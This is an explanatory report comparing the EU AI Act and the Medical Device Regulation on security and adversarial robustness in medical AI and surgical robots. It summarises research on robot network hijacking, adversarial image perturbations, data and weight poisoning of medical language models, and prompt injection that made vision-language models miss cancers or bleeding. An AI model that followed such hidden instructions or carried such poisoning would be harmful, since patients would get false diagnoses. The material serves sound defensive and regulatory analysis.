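# Security and adversarial robustness in the EU AI Act, from draft to law, compared with the Medical Device Regulation

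## The two regulations, and the difference between safety and security

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and the AI Act set the conditions for selling products in the European Union. The MDR, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, covers medical devices, from bandages to surgical robots. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers artificial intelligence systems. Its strictest product requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most medical devices that contain AI and need an outside assessment. Both laws bind companies directly in every member state. A surgical robot that uses AI to help guide an instrument generally has to satisfy both.

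The AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) differ in how they treat deliberate attacks. Since its first draft in 2021, the AI Act has included attacks on AI systems among the things a developer must guard against. The MDR covers attacks mainly as another way a patient could be harmed. *Dissecting liabilities in adversarial surgical robot failures* (Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja, 2022) drew this contrast while the AI Act was still a draft, and recommended the draft's approach for all EU product law.

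### How EU product law works

Most EU product laws follow a common pattern, the new legislative framework, which dates from 2008. Its central template, Decision 768/2008, contains model definitions and procedures that lawmakers reuse in each new law, so lifts and toys are checked in roughly the same way. The European Commission's *New legislative framework* page lists thirty laws that build on the template or align with it, including the MDR and the AI Act.

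The law itself sets general essential requirements, which are results the product has to achieve. The MDR lists these requirements in Annex I as "general safety and performance requirements". One requires manufacturers to develop a device's software in line with the "state of the art", without specifying which tests to run or how strong a password has to be.

In the *Call for Evidence on the Revision of the New Legislative Framework*, CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards bodies, describe a division of labour in which legislators set the essential requirements and experts write the standards that fill in the detail. A standard written at the Commission's request becomes a harmonised standard. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that the product meets the requirements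 the standard covers. Manufacturers may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then show compliance some other way. The Commission counted more than 3,600 harmonised standards in a proposal posted online by the Danish parliament's European affairs committee (Europaudvalget, 2025).

According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), standards take six years to write on average, and in October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting that to four. Six years is a long time in computer security. If the standards bodies don't deliver, some product laws let the Commission write "common specifications" itself.

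The next step is the conformity assessment, which checks that the product meets the requirements. The manufacturer does this alone for an ordinary bandage, but for a surgical robot, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a member state) must also examine the manufacturer's work. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the product as its own declaration that the product complies with the rules. The Product Compliance Institute's *Public consultation on updating the New Legislative Framework and EU product rules* (2025) reports that consumer organisations are worried because people often mistake the mark for a seal of quality.

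After the sale, national regulators called competent authorities take over, and their work is called market surveillance. Under the MDR, an authority can demand documents, test devices in a laboratory, inspect a company unannounced and, if necessary, force a device off the market. Ashton (2026) reports in *European product act*, written for the European Parliament's research service, that authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before, and that the Commission called market surveillance "insufficient". Those figures cover products in general, so they are weak evidence about hospital robots. Orgalim, an association of technology industries, complains that authorities concentrate on consumer goods and neglect products that businesses buy.

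The effect of a legal duty to resist attacks depends on every one of these stages. Suppose the law requires an AI system to withstand tampering, but no standard describes a suitable test, the notified body employs nobody who has attacked an AI system, and the authority reads only the paperwork. The duty may then change very little about the product. A comparison of the two laws therefore has to cover who checks a device and what those people know, as well as the wording of the requirements.

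The MDR calls the company responsible the "manufacturer", while the AI Act calls it the "provider". For a device with AI inside, these are often the same firm. A hospital that uses the system is a "deployer" under the AI Act.

### From the 2021 draft to the 2026 amendment

The MDR, the older of the two laws, dates from 5 April 2017. It replaced two earlier directives and has applied in full since 26 May 2021. *Updated guidance on implementation of EU product rules*, from the British standards body BSI, attributes the MDR's greater emphasis on software, a product's whole life cycle and the competence of notified bodies to developments in the EU's general framework for product rules.

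On 21 April 2021, five weeks before the MDR applied in full, the European Commission published its draft of the AI Act, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)*, COM(2021) 206. The draft combined bans on certain uses of AI, requirements for high-risk systems, and transparency rules for systems that interact with people or generate content. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja worked from this draft.

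Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then spent three years amending it. Their changes included a new chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The final Act is dated 13 June 2024. It was published in the Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its obligations due to start in stages up to August 2027.

That schedule did not hold, largely because the standards were late. In May 2023 the Commission had asked for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, which covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, and were still developing the rest. This history is from the European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated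 October 2026).

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union responded with the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to its preamble, delays in the standards and in national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment changed parts of the Act and postponed others, including the rules for AI inside medical devices, which now apply from August 2028.

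The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026. Its footnotes date Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June, so the Parliament briefing's date of 29 May for adoption by both institutions looks like a mistake. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

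### A worn gear and an intruder

Suppose that halfway through an operation the arm of a surgical robot jumps and cuts the patient.

A surgical robot can make the same wrong cut for two different reasons. A gear may have worn down, so that the arm drifted a little from the surgeon's commands without anyone noticing, and then slipped. That is a safety failure, which means harm from a fault or from wear. Or an intruder may have got into the control software and sent the motors a command that the surgeon never gave. That is a security failure, because someone meant to make the device fail or to misuse it.

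Both causes are realistic. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja include gear wear and shifting belt tension in their list of failures without an attacker. For the intruder, they cite experiments by Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues on the RAVEN II, an open research platform that resembles current surgical robots. An attacker with access to the console or the control software could inject false inputs or motor commands, making the robot jump, move in other unintended ways or stop suddenly.

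The manufacturer has to handle the two failures differently. An engineer can run a gear through a million cycles, estimate when it will fail and schedule a replacement in time. Unlike a gear, an intruder adapts to what the manufacturer does. Intruders look for situations the testers left out, choose the worst moment to attack, and try something else once the manufacturer has fixed the first vulnerability. Ten years without an accident is therefore good evidence about a robot's gears but rather poor evidence about its resistance to attack.

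In practice, safety and security can be hard to tell apart. Surgical robots of the kind in the paper need a network connection, so a security breach can directly cause a safety failure. An attacker can also make the result look like an accident. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja give the example of someone who takes over an internet-connected light bulb in the operating theatre and subtly changes the lighting, so that the robot's image recognition fails. Because the attacker never touches the robot, an investigator who examined only the robot would find that its image recognition worked poorly in shadows, which is an ordinary fault.

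Some security failures injure nobody. For example, an intruder could record a surgeon's control instructions over many operations, reconstruct the surgeon's technique and sell it. A law that addresses only the injuries that attacks cause gives little protection against such theft.

Ignoring the distinction helps in one setting, the compensation of injured patients. Most of the paper concerns how this works in Denmark, and it praises a public scheme there that pays when the machine failed, whatever the cause. The patient doesn't have to prove that a hacker was involved, which might be impossible. That approach seems right for compensation, but it doesn't carry over to prevention, since a manufacturer who treats attacks like mechanical wear will probably run the wrong tests.

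In their paper, Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja use "adversarial attack" for any deliberate attempt to make a robot fail, including hijacking its network connection. In AI research the term usually has the narrower meaning of a deliberate attempt to make an AI system err or leak information, for example through altered inputs or corrupted training data. The RAVEN II experiments needed no AI in the robot. A law on AI might therefore do a lot about adversarial attacks in the narrow sense and still leave much of what worries them to other rules. Machine-learning researchers often use "robustness" to mean resistance to attackers, but in the AI Act it means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity.

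### Three claims about the draft

The AI Act takes up about a page of the paper. In section 4.6, with footnotes 84 and 85 as support, Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja make three claims:

1. The 2021 draft considers security and adversarial attacks, and the MDR does not. They cite Articles 14 and 15 of the draft.
2. The draft requires regulators and their staff to have certain qualities. They cite Article 59.
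3. "Expanding this approach to all product regulation in the EU would be very beneficial."

Later sections test each claim against the laws as they now stand.

The claim about attacks rests mainly on Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 14 covers human oversight of AI systems, and the paper doesn't explain how that helps against an attacker. The contrast with the MDR is also weaker than the sentence suggests. Earlier, the paper identifies a requirement in MDR Annex I that manufacturers set minimum IT security measures. In the paper's interpretation, several of the MDR's general duties also cover attacks, though this relies partly on official guidance that is not legally binding. The abstract concludes that current EU law does consider security, but without literal wording. The claim is therefore best read as being about how openly and specifically each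 law deals with attackers.

The claim about staff grew out of a complaint about the MDR. Article 101 requires member states to designate competent authorities, but the authors found nothing in it about specialists who could judge a device's security. They call the result "a worrying environment for effective enforcement". To them, Article 59 of the draft AI Act, on national authorities, looked like the remedy. It is a little unclear how strong a remedy they thought it was, because they write in section 4.6 that the draft "will require" these qualities, but in an earlier footnote only that there is "room to require" them.

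The recommendation to extend the approach is the boldest of the three and the least supported. The stated reason is that the requirements are rigorous and future-proof, provided that people follow them "loyally". Section 4.6 contains no cost estimate and no analysis of any other product law. It is also unclear how much of the approach should be extended. The earlier footnote is only about expert staff, with the suggestion that this should "probably" spread to all types of regulation, but Section 4.6 seems to include the requirements on attacks as well.

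The 2008 template would be one place to make such a change, since new product laws draw on it. The Commission has been reviewing the template and held a public consultation from November 2025 to February 2026. Ashton lists the main themes in the Commission's summary of the responses as digital product passports, the circular economy and the bodies that assess conformity, a list that does not include protection against attackers.

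## How attacks on medical AI work and how resistance to them is measured

Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja sort the deliberate failures of a surgical robot into six categories:

1. Manipulation: the attacker covertly changes commands inside the system, so that the arm jumps, drifts or stops.
2. Subverting control: the attacker takes the robot over, for instance through the network that carries the surgeon's commands.
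3. Reprogramming: the attacker changes the robot's software. The authors had no practical example of this on a surgical robot.
4. Misappropriation of trade secrets: the theft of the surgeon's technique.
5. Poisoning the feedback loop: the attacker alters the camera picture or other signals on their way to the surgeon, who then makes a harmful movement in good faith.
6. Software vulnerabilities: flaws that an attacker can use to cause further failures.

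Software vulnerabilities fit awkwardly in the list because they are weaknesses, while the other entries are actions. The paper also speculates about who would carry out which attacks, with attackers ranging from disgruntled employees and rival manufacturers to criminals and nation states. It assumes that employees and rivals would avoid anything that could injure a patient, which seems optimistic for disgruntled employees.

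None of the six categories requires the robot to contain AI. In most of them, the attacker gets into the network or the control software, and the machine acts on a message it should have rejected. AI adds another means of attack. A learned model is software that gets its behaviour from training examples instead of a programmer's rules, and an attacker can make it err through inputs it is supposed to accept, such as an X-ray from the hospital's own scanner. Encrypting the network does not protect against an X-ray that someone altered before sending it. The paper's clearest example of an attack through accepted inputs is the hacked light bulb in the operating theatre.

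### Attacks on the network and the control software

In the best-known experiments on surgical robots, reported in *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015), Bonaci, Herron and colleagues attacked the link between the surgeon's console and the RAVEN II research robot. Twenty engineering students used the robot to move rubber blocks between pegs, a simplified version of a standard exercise for surgeons, while a computer on the same network interfered with the messages.

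Delaying the messages made the task take about five times as long on average. Altering them did less damage than one might expect. Five volunteers worked under that attack and rated its difficulty. All five finished the task, and they adjusted within about a second and a half even when the team inverted the robot's arms, though that is a long time if the instrument is inside a patient. Random combinations of alterations did cause dropped blocks and emergency stops.

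The takeover attacks were more serious. The team could lock out the operator and control the robot. It could also trigger the emergency stop with a single message, and keep triggering it so that nobody could restart the robot. Engineers add an emergency stop to protect the patient from a fault, but an attacker could easily use it to halt the operation. Bonaci and colleagues considered this the most surprising of the problems specific to remotely operated robots.

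Much of the remedy was standard security practice. The robot accepted valid messages from any source, which the team called almost certainly an oversight in development. Encrypting the traffic used about 3 megabytes of memory and no noticeable processing power. But encryption might slow the robot's video too much, and it doesn't stop an attacker from flooding the connection with useless data.

It is doubtful how much of this applied to hospitals at the time. The RAVEN II was not in clinical use, according to *Researchers hack a teleoperated surgical robot to reveal security flaws* (Langston, 2015), a news release from the team's university. Surgeons typically sat in the same room as the patient and used a secure, hardwired connection, which would have made the attacks much harder.

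Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, assumed that the attacker had already broken into the hospital's network and reached the robot's control system. They called such access "not only feasible but quite probable", citing reports of break-ins at hospitals and of a vulnerability in a commercial robot's firewall, but they didn't test the assumption. Their malicious software waited for a critical moment and then made the RAVEN II's arms jump by a few millimetres within a few milliseconds.

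The attack got past the robot's safety checks against excessive movements. The team then built a detector that uses a model of the arm's physics to predict what each command will do before the arm carries it out. It detected and countered malicious commands with an average accuracy of 90%.

### Small changes to an image

The most studied attack on a learned model is a small change to its input. Instead of the true scan x, the attacker submits

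x' = x + δ

where δ is a change to the pixels. No pixel may change by more than a bound ε, which keeps the alteration hard to see. Within that bound, the attacker chooses the δ that raises the model's error the most.

Invisible changes to an image can affect a model's output. A common explanation, repeated in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018), is that neural networks consist largely of linear pieces. The simplest case is a model that multiplies each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 greyscale image by a weight of size w, positive or negative, and adds up the results. If each pixel changes by 0.02 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically moves by 0.02 × √50,176 × w, or about 4.5w. An attacker who knows the sign of every weight can make all the changes push the total in the same direction.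 The total then moves by 0.02 × 50,176 × w, or about 1,000w, although each pixel still changes by only 0.02.

Finlayson and colleagues tried this on three medical classifiers built to resemble the leading published ones. One was designed to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one melanoma in photographs of skin. The bound ε was 0.02 on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or about five of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file.

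The researchers ran each attack in two versions. In the "white box" version, the attacker has the model itself. In the "black box" version, the attacker has only a substitute model, uses it to work out how to change the image, and hopes the change also works on the target model. The researchers also tested adversarial patches, which are conspicuous stickers that an attacker can place on any image, and compared them with patches cut from ordinary medical images.

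| Accuracy of the model on | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, white box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, black box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from an ordinary image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The white-box attack with invisible changes made the models misclassify every image, with an average confidence of 100%. A hospital therefore couldn't catch the attack by sending low-confidence results to a doctor. The black-box results probably overstate the attack's success somewhat, because the substitute model had the same architecture as the target. But Finlayson and colleagues note that nearly all successful medical image models of the time came from a small set of pretrained networks, so a real attacker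 might have guessed the architecture.

Medical images may be easier to attack than ordinary photographs. Scanners take them in standard positions and lighting, so the attacker's change doesn't have to survive odd angles or shadows. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) reports that Ma and colleagues found medical images significantly more vulnerable than natural ones. They suggested this was because medical images have complex features and because the networks used were designed for natural images and may be larger than a medical task needs. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* deals with the same attacks on models that classify heart recordings.

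The most plausible motive for an attack in the 2018 paper is money. Finlayson and colleagues describe a dermatologist in Florida who received 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. Suppose an insurer required an AI system to confirm each diagnosis before it paid. A dishonest doctor could alter borderline images so that the system always agreed, and a human reviewer would find it hard to object, since experts disagree about borderline images. An insurer could do the reverse to avoid paying. In these scenarios the attacker is authorised to submit images, so a password gives no protection.

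One proposed defence is for scanners to store a digital fingerprint of every image at the moment of capture, so that anyone could detect later tampering. This would help against invisible changes to a file. It fails if someone sticks an adversarial patch on the lens, because the first image the scanner records already contains the patch.

### Poisoned training data and stolen models

An attacker can also act earlier, by corrupting the examples the model learns from. This is called data poisoning, and it differs from "poisoning the feedback loop" in the robot taxonomy, which means falsifying what the surgeon sees. *Cybersecurity of AI medical devices*, by Biasin, Kamenjašević and Rosager Ludvigsen, describes experiments from 2015 in which adding false records cut the accuracy of models on healthcare datasets by as much as 24%, a loss that would be fairly easy to notice.

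Later work on language models is more worrying because ordinary tests missed the damage. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of text for training such models. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) with medical misinformation. In one version of the experiment, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

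That rise is modest, but the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard tests for medical language models, so a buyer who compared test scores would have had no reason to prefer the clean model. Alber and colleagues built a filter that checks a model's answers against a database of established medical relationships, and it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the filter's precision was 81.3%, so nearly a fifth of what it flagged was harmless.

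An attacker with access to a finished model can corrupt it without touching the training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a model's weights, the numerical values learned in training, was enough to plant false medical facts. The experiment covered 1,025 such facts, and the model's performance on other biomedical tasks did not noticeably decline. A hospital that downloads a model from a third party therefore has to trust everyone who has handled it.

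Extraction attacks take information out of a model. An attacker may query a model many times and use the answers to build a copy, or to infer details of the patients whose records the developer used for training. Biasin and colleagues list both the source code and the training data as being at risk. Extraction doesn't injure anyone directly, but a black-box attacker can use a good copy to prepare altered inputs, so extraction can be the first step of an attack that does cause harm.

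### Instructions hidden in what the model reads

Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in the material the model processes. This works because the models receive instructions and material in the same form, as text or images, and don't reliably keep the two apart. For example, an attacker can hide the words "report a healthy organ" in a scan, and a model asked to describe the scan may follow that instruction. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or any mathematics.

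Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested this with images of confirmed cancers from 18 patients. The images included CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, endoscopy, tissue samples and photographs of skin. The team placed the instruction in the accompanying text, in the image itself or in the image before it, and sometimes made the writing tiny or almost the same shade as the background. It ran 594 attacks on four models.

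| Model | Cancers missed, no attack | Cancers missed, with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The models also performed poorly without an attack, and nobody should have used them to rule out cancer. Every image contained a tumour, so the experiment couldn't test whether an injection would also cause false alarms.

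Clusmann and colleagues tried two defences, separately and together. They instructed the models to behave ethically, and they had a second copy of the model check the first one's answer for signs of manipulation. For three of the four models, neither defence worked. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instructions cut the rate of successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%.

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 short clips of surgical video rather than still images. The eight kinds of task included spotting bleeding, finding a forgotten gauze sponge and judging the surgeon's skill. Without an attack, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 80% of the time. False text in the prompt reduced that to 45%, and a false message shown throughout the video reduced it to 50%. The other three models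 started between 65% and 74% and fell to between 16% and 26% under the same two attacks.

When a message on the screen falsely reported no bleeding, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on clips with visible bleeding fell from 100% to 77%. When the message falsely reported bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on clips without bleeding fell from 70% to 3%. Messages that looked like ordinary device information were often less effective but still misled every model to some degree. Asking the models to reason step by step helped Qwen 2.5-VL but made GPT-o4-mini-high perform worse.

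Zhang and colleagues think an attacker would most likely get in through the connection between the endoscope's video unit and the model, especially if the model runs in the cloud. This would be a network attack of the kind Bonaci's team carried out, with the model as its target. Authenticating the video would therefore block this route, but it would do little in the situation Clusmann and colleagues describe, where a patient's images arrive from an outside clinic on an unprotected disc.

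The eight models in the two experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to newer models. All eight were general-purpose models that no manufacturer was selling as surgical devices.

### Attacks on devices in clinical use

None of the experiments above involved a device that was treating patients, and none of these works reports an attack on the learned model inside such a device. In 2024, Biasin and colleagues knew of no successful poisoning attack on a machine-learning system, though they noted that many consider poisoning the most significant threat to such systems. The fraud scenarios in the 2018 paper were hypothetical.

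Ransomware and similar attacks target hospitals' ordinary computers rather than their AI. Zhang and colleagues report that such attacks on healthcare escalated between 2010 and 2024 and now compromise millions of patient records each year. Criminals who can make money from ransomware have little reason to learn how to mislead a hospital's X-ray software.

The lack of known cases is rather weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a misread scan looks like an ordinary mistake and hospitals have no routine way to check whether someone caused it on purpose. Without a record of injured patients, the case for a legal duty to resist attacks on models rests mostly on laboratory results and on what attackers could gain. The case is stronger for attacks that reach a device through the hospital's network.

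### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

To show that a model resists altered inputs, a manufacturer has to measure that resistance. The usual starting point is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test cases that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share of test cases that it still gets right when an attacker may alter each one within the bound ε.

Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 scans correctly, and a tester then attacks every scan with changes of up to ε. If the attack makes 250 of the correct answers wrong, leaving 700, clean accuracy is 95% and robust accuracy is 70%. A manufacturer could also report the same result as 74% of correct answers staying correct (700 out of 950), which sounds better.

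The 70% holds only for that attack and that ε. A larger ε gives the attacker more room, so the figure can only fall or stay the same. The choice of attack matters just as much. Strictly, a scan should count as robust only if no permitted change leads to a wrong answer, but a tester can't try every change. The tester searches for a harmful change with one method, and counts the scan as robust if that method finds none. A better method might overturn another 300 answers, and robust accuracy would drop to 40% although the model hadn't changed. Robust accuracy measured by testing is therefore an upper limit on the true figure.

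High measured robust accuracy has misled researchers before. Finlayson and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis of promising defences that hid the information attackers usually use to find a harmful change. Standard attacks failed against these defences, so their measured robust accuracy was high. But the harmful changes still existed, and the analysts quickly broke the defences using other search methods.

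Raising robust accuracy often lowers clean accuracy, which in medicine means more wrong diagnoses. Suppose the manufacturer retrains the model from the example, and it now gets 900 scans right without an attack and 800 under attack. Per thousand patients, that is 50 more wrong results in ordinary use and 100 fewer if an attacker alters every scan. If the altered scans were chosen at random, the retrained model would make fewer errors overall only if an attacker altered more than a third of all scans, which no hospital expects. But an attacker may pick the few scans where a mistake is most valuable or most dangerous. Finlayson and colleagues call the choice between robust and clean accuracy an ethical conundrum and ask developers to quantify the trade-off.

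### Certified radius

There is a way to get a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attacker's method. It is called randomised smoothing. Instead of classifying a scan once, the system makes many copies, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every pixel. If the winning answer has a share p of the votes, and p is above one half, then no change smaller than

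R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The formula comes from the worst-case effect of a change of size d, where d is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. At worst, such a change lowers the winning answer's share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). The answer keeps its majority as long as that share is above one half, which is true whenever d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

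With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58, on a scale where 1 is the difference between black and white. This limit applies to all the pixels together. If the attacker changes every pixel of a 224 × 224 greyscale image equally, each can change by 0.58 ÷ 224, or about 0.0026, which is less than one grey level in an ordinary image file. Within the same limit, the attacker could instead change 33 pixels by 0.1 each.

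In such an image, changing every pixel by 0.02, the limit in the 2018 experiments, produces a change with a size of about 4.5. That is nearly eight times the certified radius, so the certificate wouldn't cover it.

Getting a larger radius is hard. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius only from 0.58 to 0.77. Raising σ increases it in proportion, but more noise also hides the small details that a radiologist would look for, and clean accuracy tends to fall. The system also has to classify many copies of each scan, which takes time. Because p is estimated from a limited number of copies, testers use a cautious value and accept a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

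A certificate guarantees that the model's answer stays the same, but that answer can still be wrong, for example about whether a scan shows a tumour. Testers therefore count the scans that are both correct and certified at a chosen radius. If 450 out of 1,000 scans meet both conditions, and the same smoothed system still gets 700 right under an attack with changes up to that size, its true robust accuracy is between 45% and 70%.

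### Attacks outside the test

Even a perfect result within the bound ε would not cover attacks that exceed it. Researchers use ε because they need some definition of a small change, but attackers have no reason to stay within it. An adversarial patch can change the pixels in a small area by any amount. An image moved one pixel to the left looks identical to a doctor, but the move can change thousands of pixel values by more than any realistic certificate allows.

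A sentence added to a prompt has no sensible ε, so testers measure resistance to hidden instructions by trying a list of known attacks and counting how many succeed. The usual tests can also miss poisoned data. The models that Alber and colleagues poisoned would have passed those tests, and finding the problem required checking the models' answers against outside knowledge.

The list of known attacks also grows. Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs*, argue that developers need to keep monitoring, testing and patching language models as researchers discover new attacks. They add that simple attacks still tend to succeed despite providers' safeguards, and that developers must justify their own choice of what counts as an "appropriate" level of security under the AI Act until standards exist. Robust accuracy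 measured before a device goes on sale therefore does not show how well the device will resist attacks discovered later.

Nor does a score for the model cover an intruder in the control software around it.

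## How the Medical Device Regulation treats attacks as a safety matter

The MDR has no separate rules for an altered scan, a poisoned model or an intruder in a robot's control software. Manufacturers must deal with these, as they must with worn gears, because a patient could get hurt. The duty is broad because the MDR doesn't limit the causes of injury a manufacturer must consider, but it weakens or disappears when an attack hurts nobody.

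### Risk management and quality management

Article 10(2) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the MDR, requires manufacturers to run a risk management system, and Section 3 of Annex I sets out the steps. The manufacturer identifies the device's "known and foreseeable hazards", estimates the risks from intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and eliminates or controls them. The process continues for the whole life of the device, so the manufacturer has to revise its work when problems occur with devices in hospitals.

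Section 4 ranks the possible controls. The manufacturer should first try to fix the design. If a surgical robot accepts commands from any computer on the network, as the RAVEN II did, the manufacturer could make it reject commands that don't come from the surgeon's console. Alarms and other protective measures come second, for risks that a better design can't remove. Warnings and training come last. A warning in the manual to keep the robot off the internet is therefore not enough if a safer design was possible.

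The MDR's wording on hazards and misuse doesn't mention attackers. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja argue that attacks count as hazards anyway, because a hijacked robotic arm endangers the patient just as a faulty one does. They would leave out stolen trade secrets and software vulnerabilities, unless these clearly lead to a further attack. This seems too narrow for vulnerabilities, because a manufacturer usually can't tell in advance which flaw an attacker will use, and the link between a flaw and an attack may become clear only after an injury.

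Article 10(9) requires a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, making and monitoring the device. As part of this system, the manufacturer has to work out which requirements of MDR Annex I apply to the device and how to meet them. For a networked robot, these include several requirements on software and access, so a manufacturer that does this properly can't overlook security.

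### The security requirements in MDR Annex I

Six provisions matter most for attacks:

| Provision | Words that bear on attacks | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 14.2(d) | "negative interaction between software and the IT environment" | Remove this risk or reduce it as far as possible |
| 17.1 | "repeatability, reliability and performance" | Design for these, and limit the harm from a single fault |
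| 17.2 | "risk management, including information security" | Develop software by the state of the art, taking these principles into account |
| 17.4 | "IT security measures, including protection against unauthorised access" | Set minimum requirements for running the software |
| 18.8 | "protect, as far as possible, against unauthorised access" | Build this protection into a powered device |
| 23.4(ab) | The same words as in 17.4 | Put those minimum requirements in the instructions for use |

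Section 17.1 uses the term "single fault condition", which comes from safety engineering. It means that one thing has gone wrong, and the engineer checks that the device still doesn't injure anyone. This test suits parts that break independently, because two rare faults seldom coincide, but an intruder can disable the alarm and move the arm at the same time. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja find it unclear whether "fault" includes an attacker's actions, and think it should.

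Section 17.4 requires the manufacturer to list what the software needs from its surroundings, such as a firewall or a separate network, but doesn't directly require the device to be secure. Section 23.4(ab) requires the manufacturer to give that list to the hospital. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja worry that manufacturers can set these requirements themselves, and that weak ones may not stop more complicated attacks.

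Section 18.8 is the most direct of the six, because it concerns the design of the device itself. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja discuss sections 17.1, 17.2 and 17.4 but not this one. Section 18.8 covers only unauthorised access that could stop the device from working as intended. It doesn't clearly cover a dishonest doctor who submits altered images, because the doctor has permission to submit images. Nor does it clearly cover the hacker who dims the lights in the operating theatre without gaining access to the robot, or a thief who copies patient data but leaves the device working as intended.

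The lighting attack might come under section 14.2(b), which covers "reasonably foreseeable external influences". Its examples include magnetic fields, humidity and radio interference, so a manufacturer could read the section without thinking of an attack that uses lighting.

### Monitoring and reporting after the sale

Article 83 requires manufacturers to monitor their devices on the market and correct problems, and Article 87 requires them to report serious incidents to the competent authority. An incident is, roughly, a malfunction, a loss of performance, an unwanted side effect or a fault in the manufacturer's information. It is serious if it led, or might have led, to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. The hijacking of a surgical robot can therefore be reportable even if the surgeon stops the robot before it harms the patient.

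Manufacturers must normally report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, according to *Cybersecurity of medical devices* (Biasin and Kamenjašević, 2022). They must report a serious public health threat within two days, and a death or an unexpected serious deterioration immediately.

These rules work reasonably well for a robot arm that jumps, but less well for a misread scan, which looks like an ordinary mistake. Article 88 may help a little, because it requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if the rise could put patients at unacceptable risk. A sudden run of wrong readings could therefore reveal an attack even if no single reading looked suspicious. An attacker who altered only a few scans would probably cause too small a rise to require a report.

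### Whether the MDR mentions security

Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja write that the MDR "does not literally mention security, adversarial failures or even robots". This is wrong about security, because the MDR's section 17.2 refers to "information security" and section 17.4 to "IT security measures". They discuss both sections, and a few lines after the quoted sentence they make an exception for "the annex".

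They may have meant that an annex counts for less than an article, but legally an annex binds manufacturers just as much. Putting security in an annex may still affect how much attention it gets. Section 18.8 is one sentence near the end of a list about power supplies and electromagnetic interference, directly after a requirement on accidental electric shocks. By contrast, the 2021 draft of the AI Act put cybersecurity in the title of an article.

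The difference in wording is more important. The MDR mentions security briefly in Annex I, which refers to security in general and to unauthorised access in particular. The regulation doesn't mention adversarial attacks on AI models, such as corrupting the training data or changing a scan by a few grey levels.

### The guidance of 2019

The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Cybersecurity for medical devices* (2019), or MDCG 2019-16, covers much of what the MDR leaves out. The group, which revised the document in July 2020, is made up of representatives of all member states, and a Commission representative chairs it.

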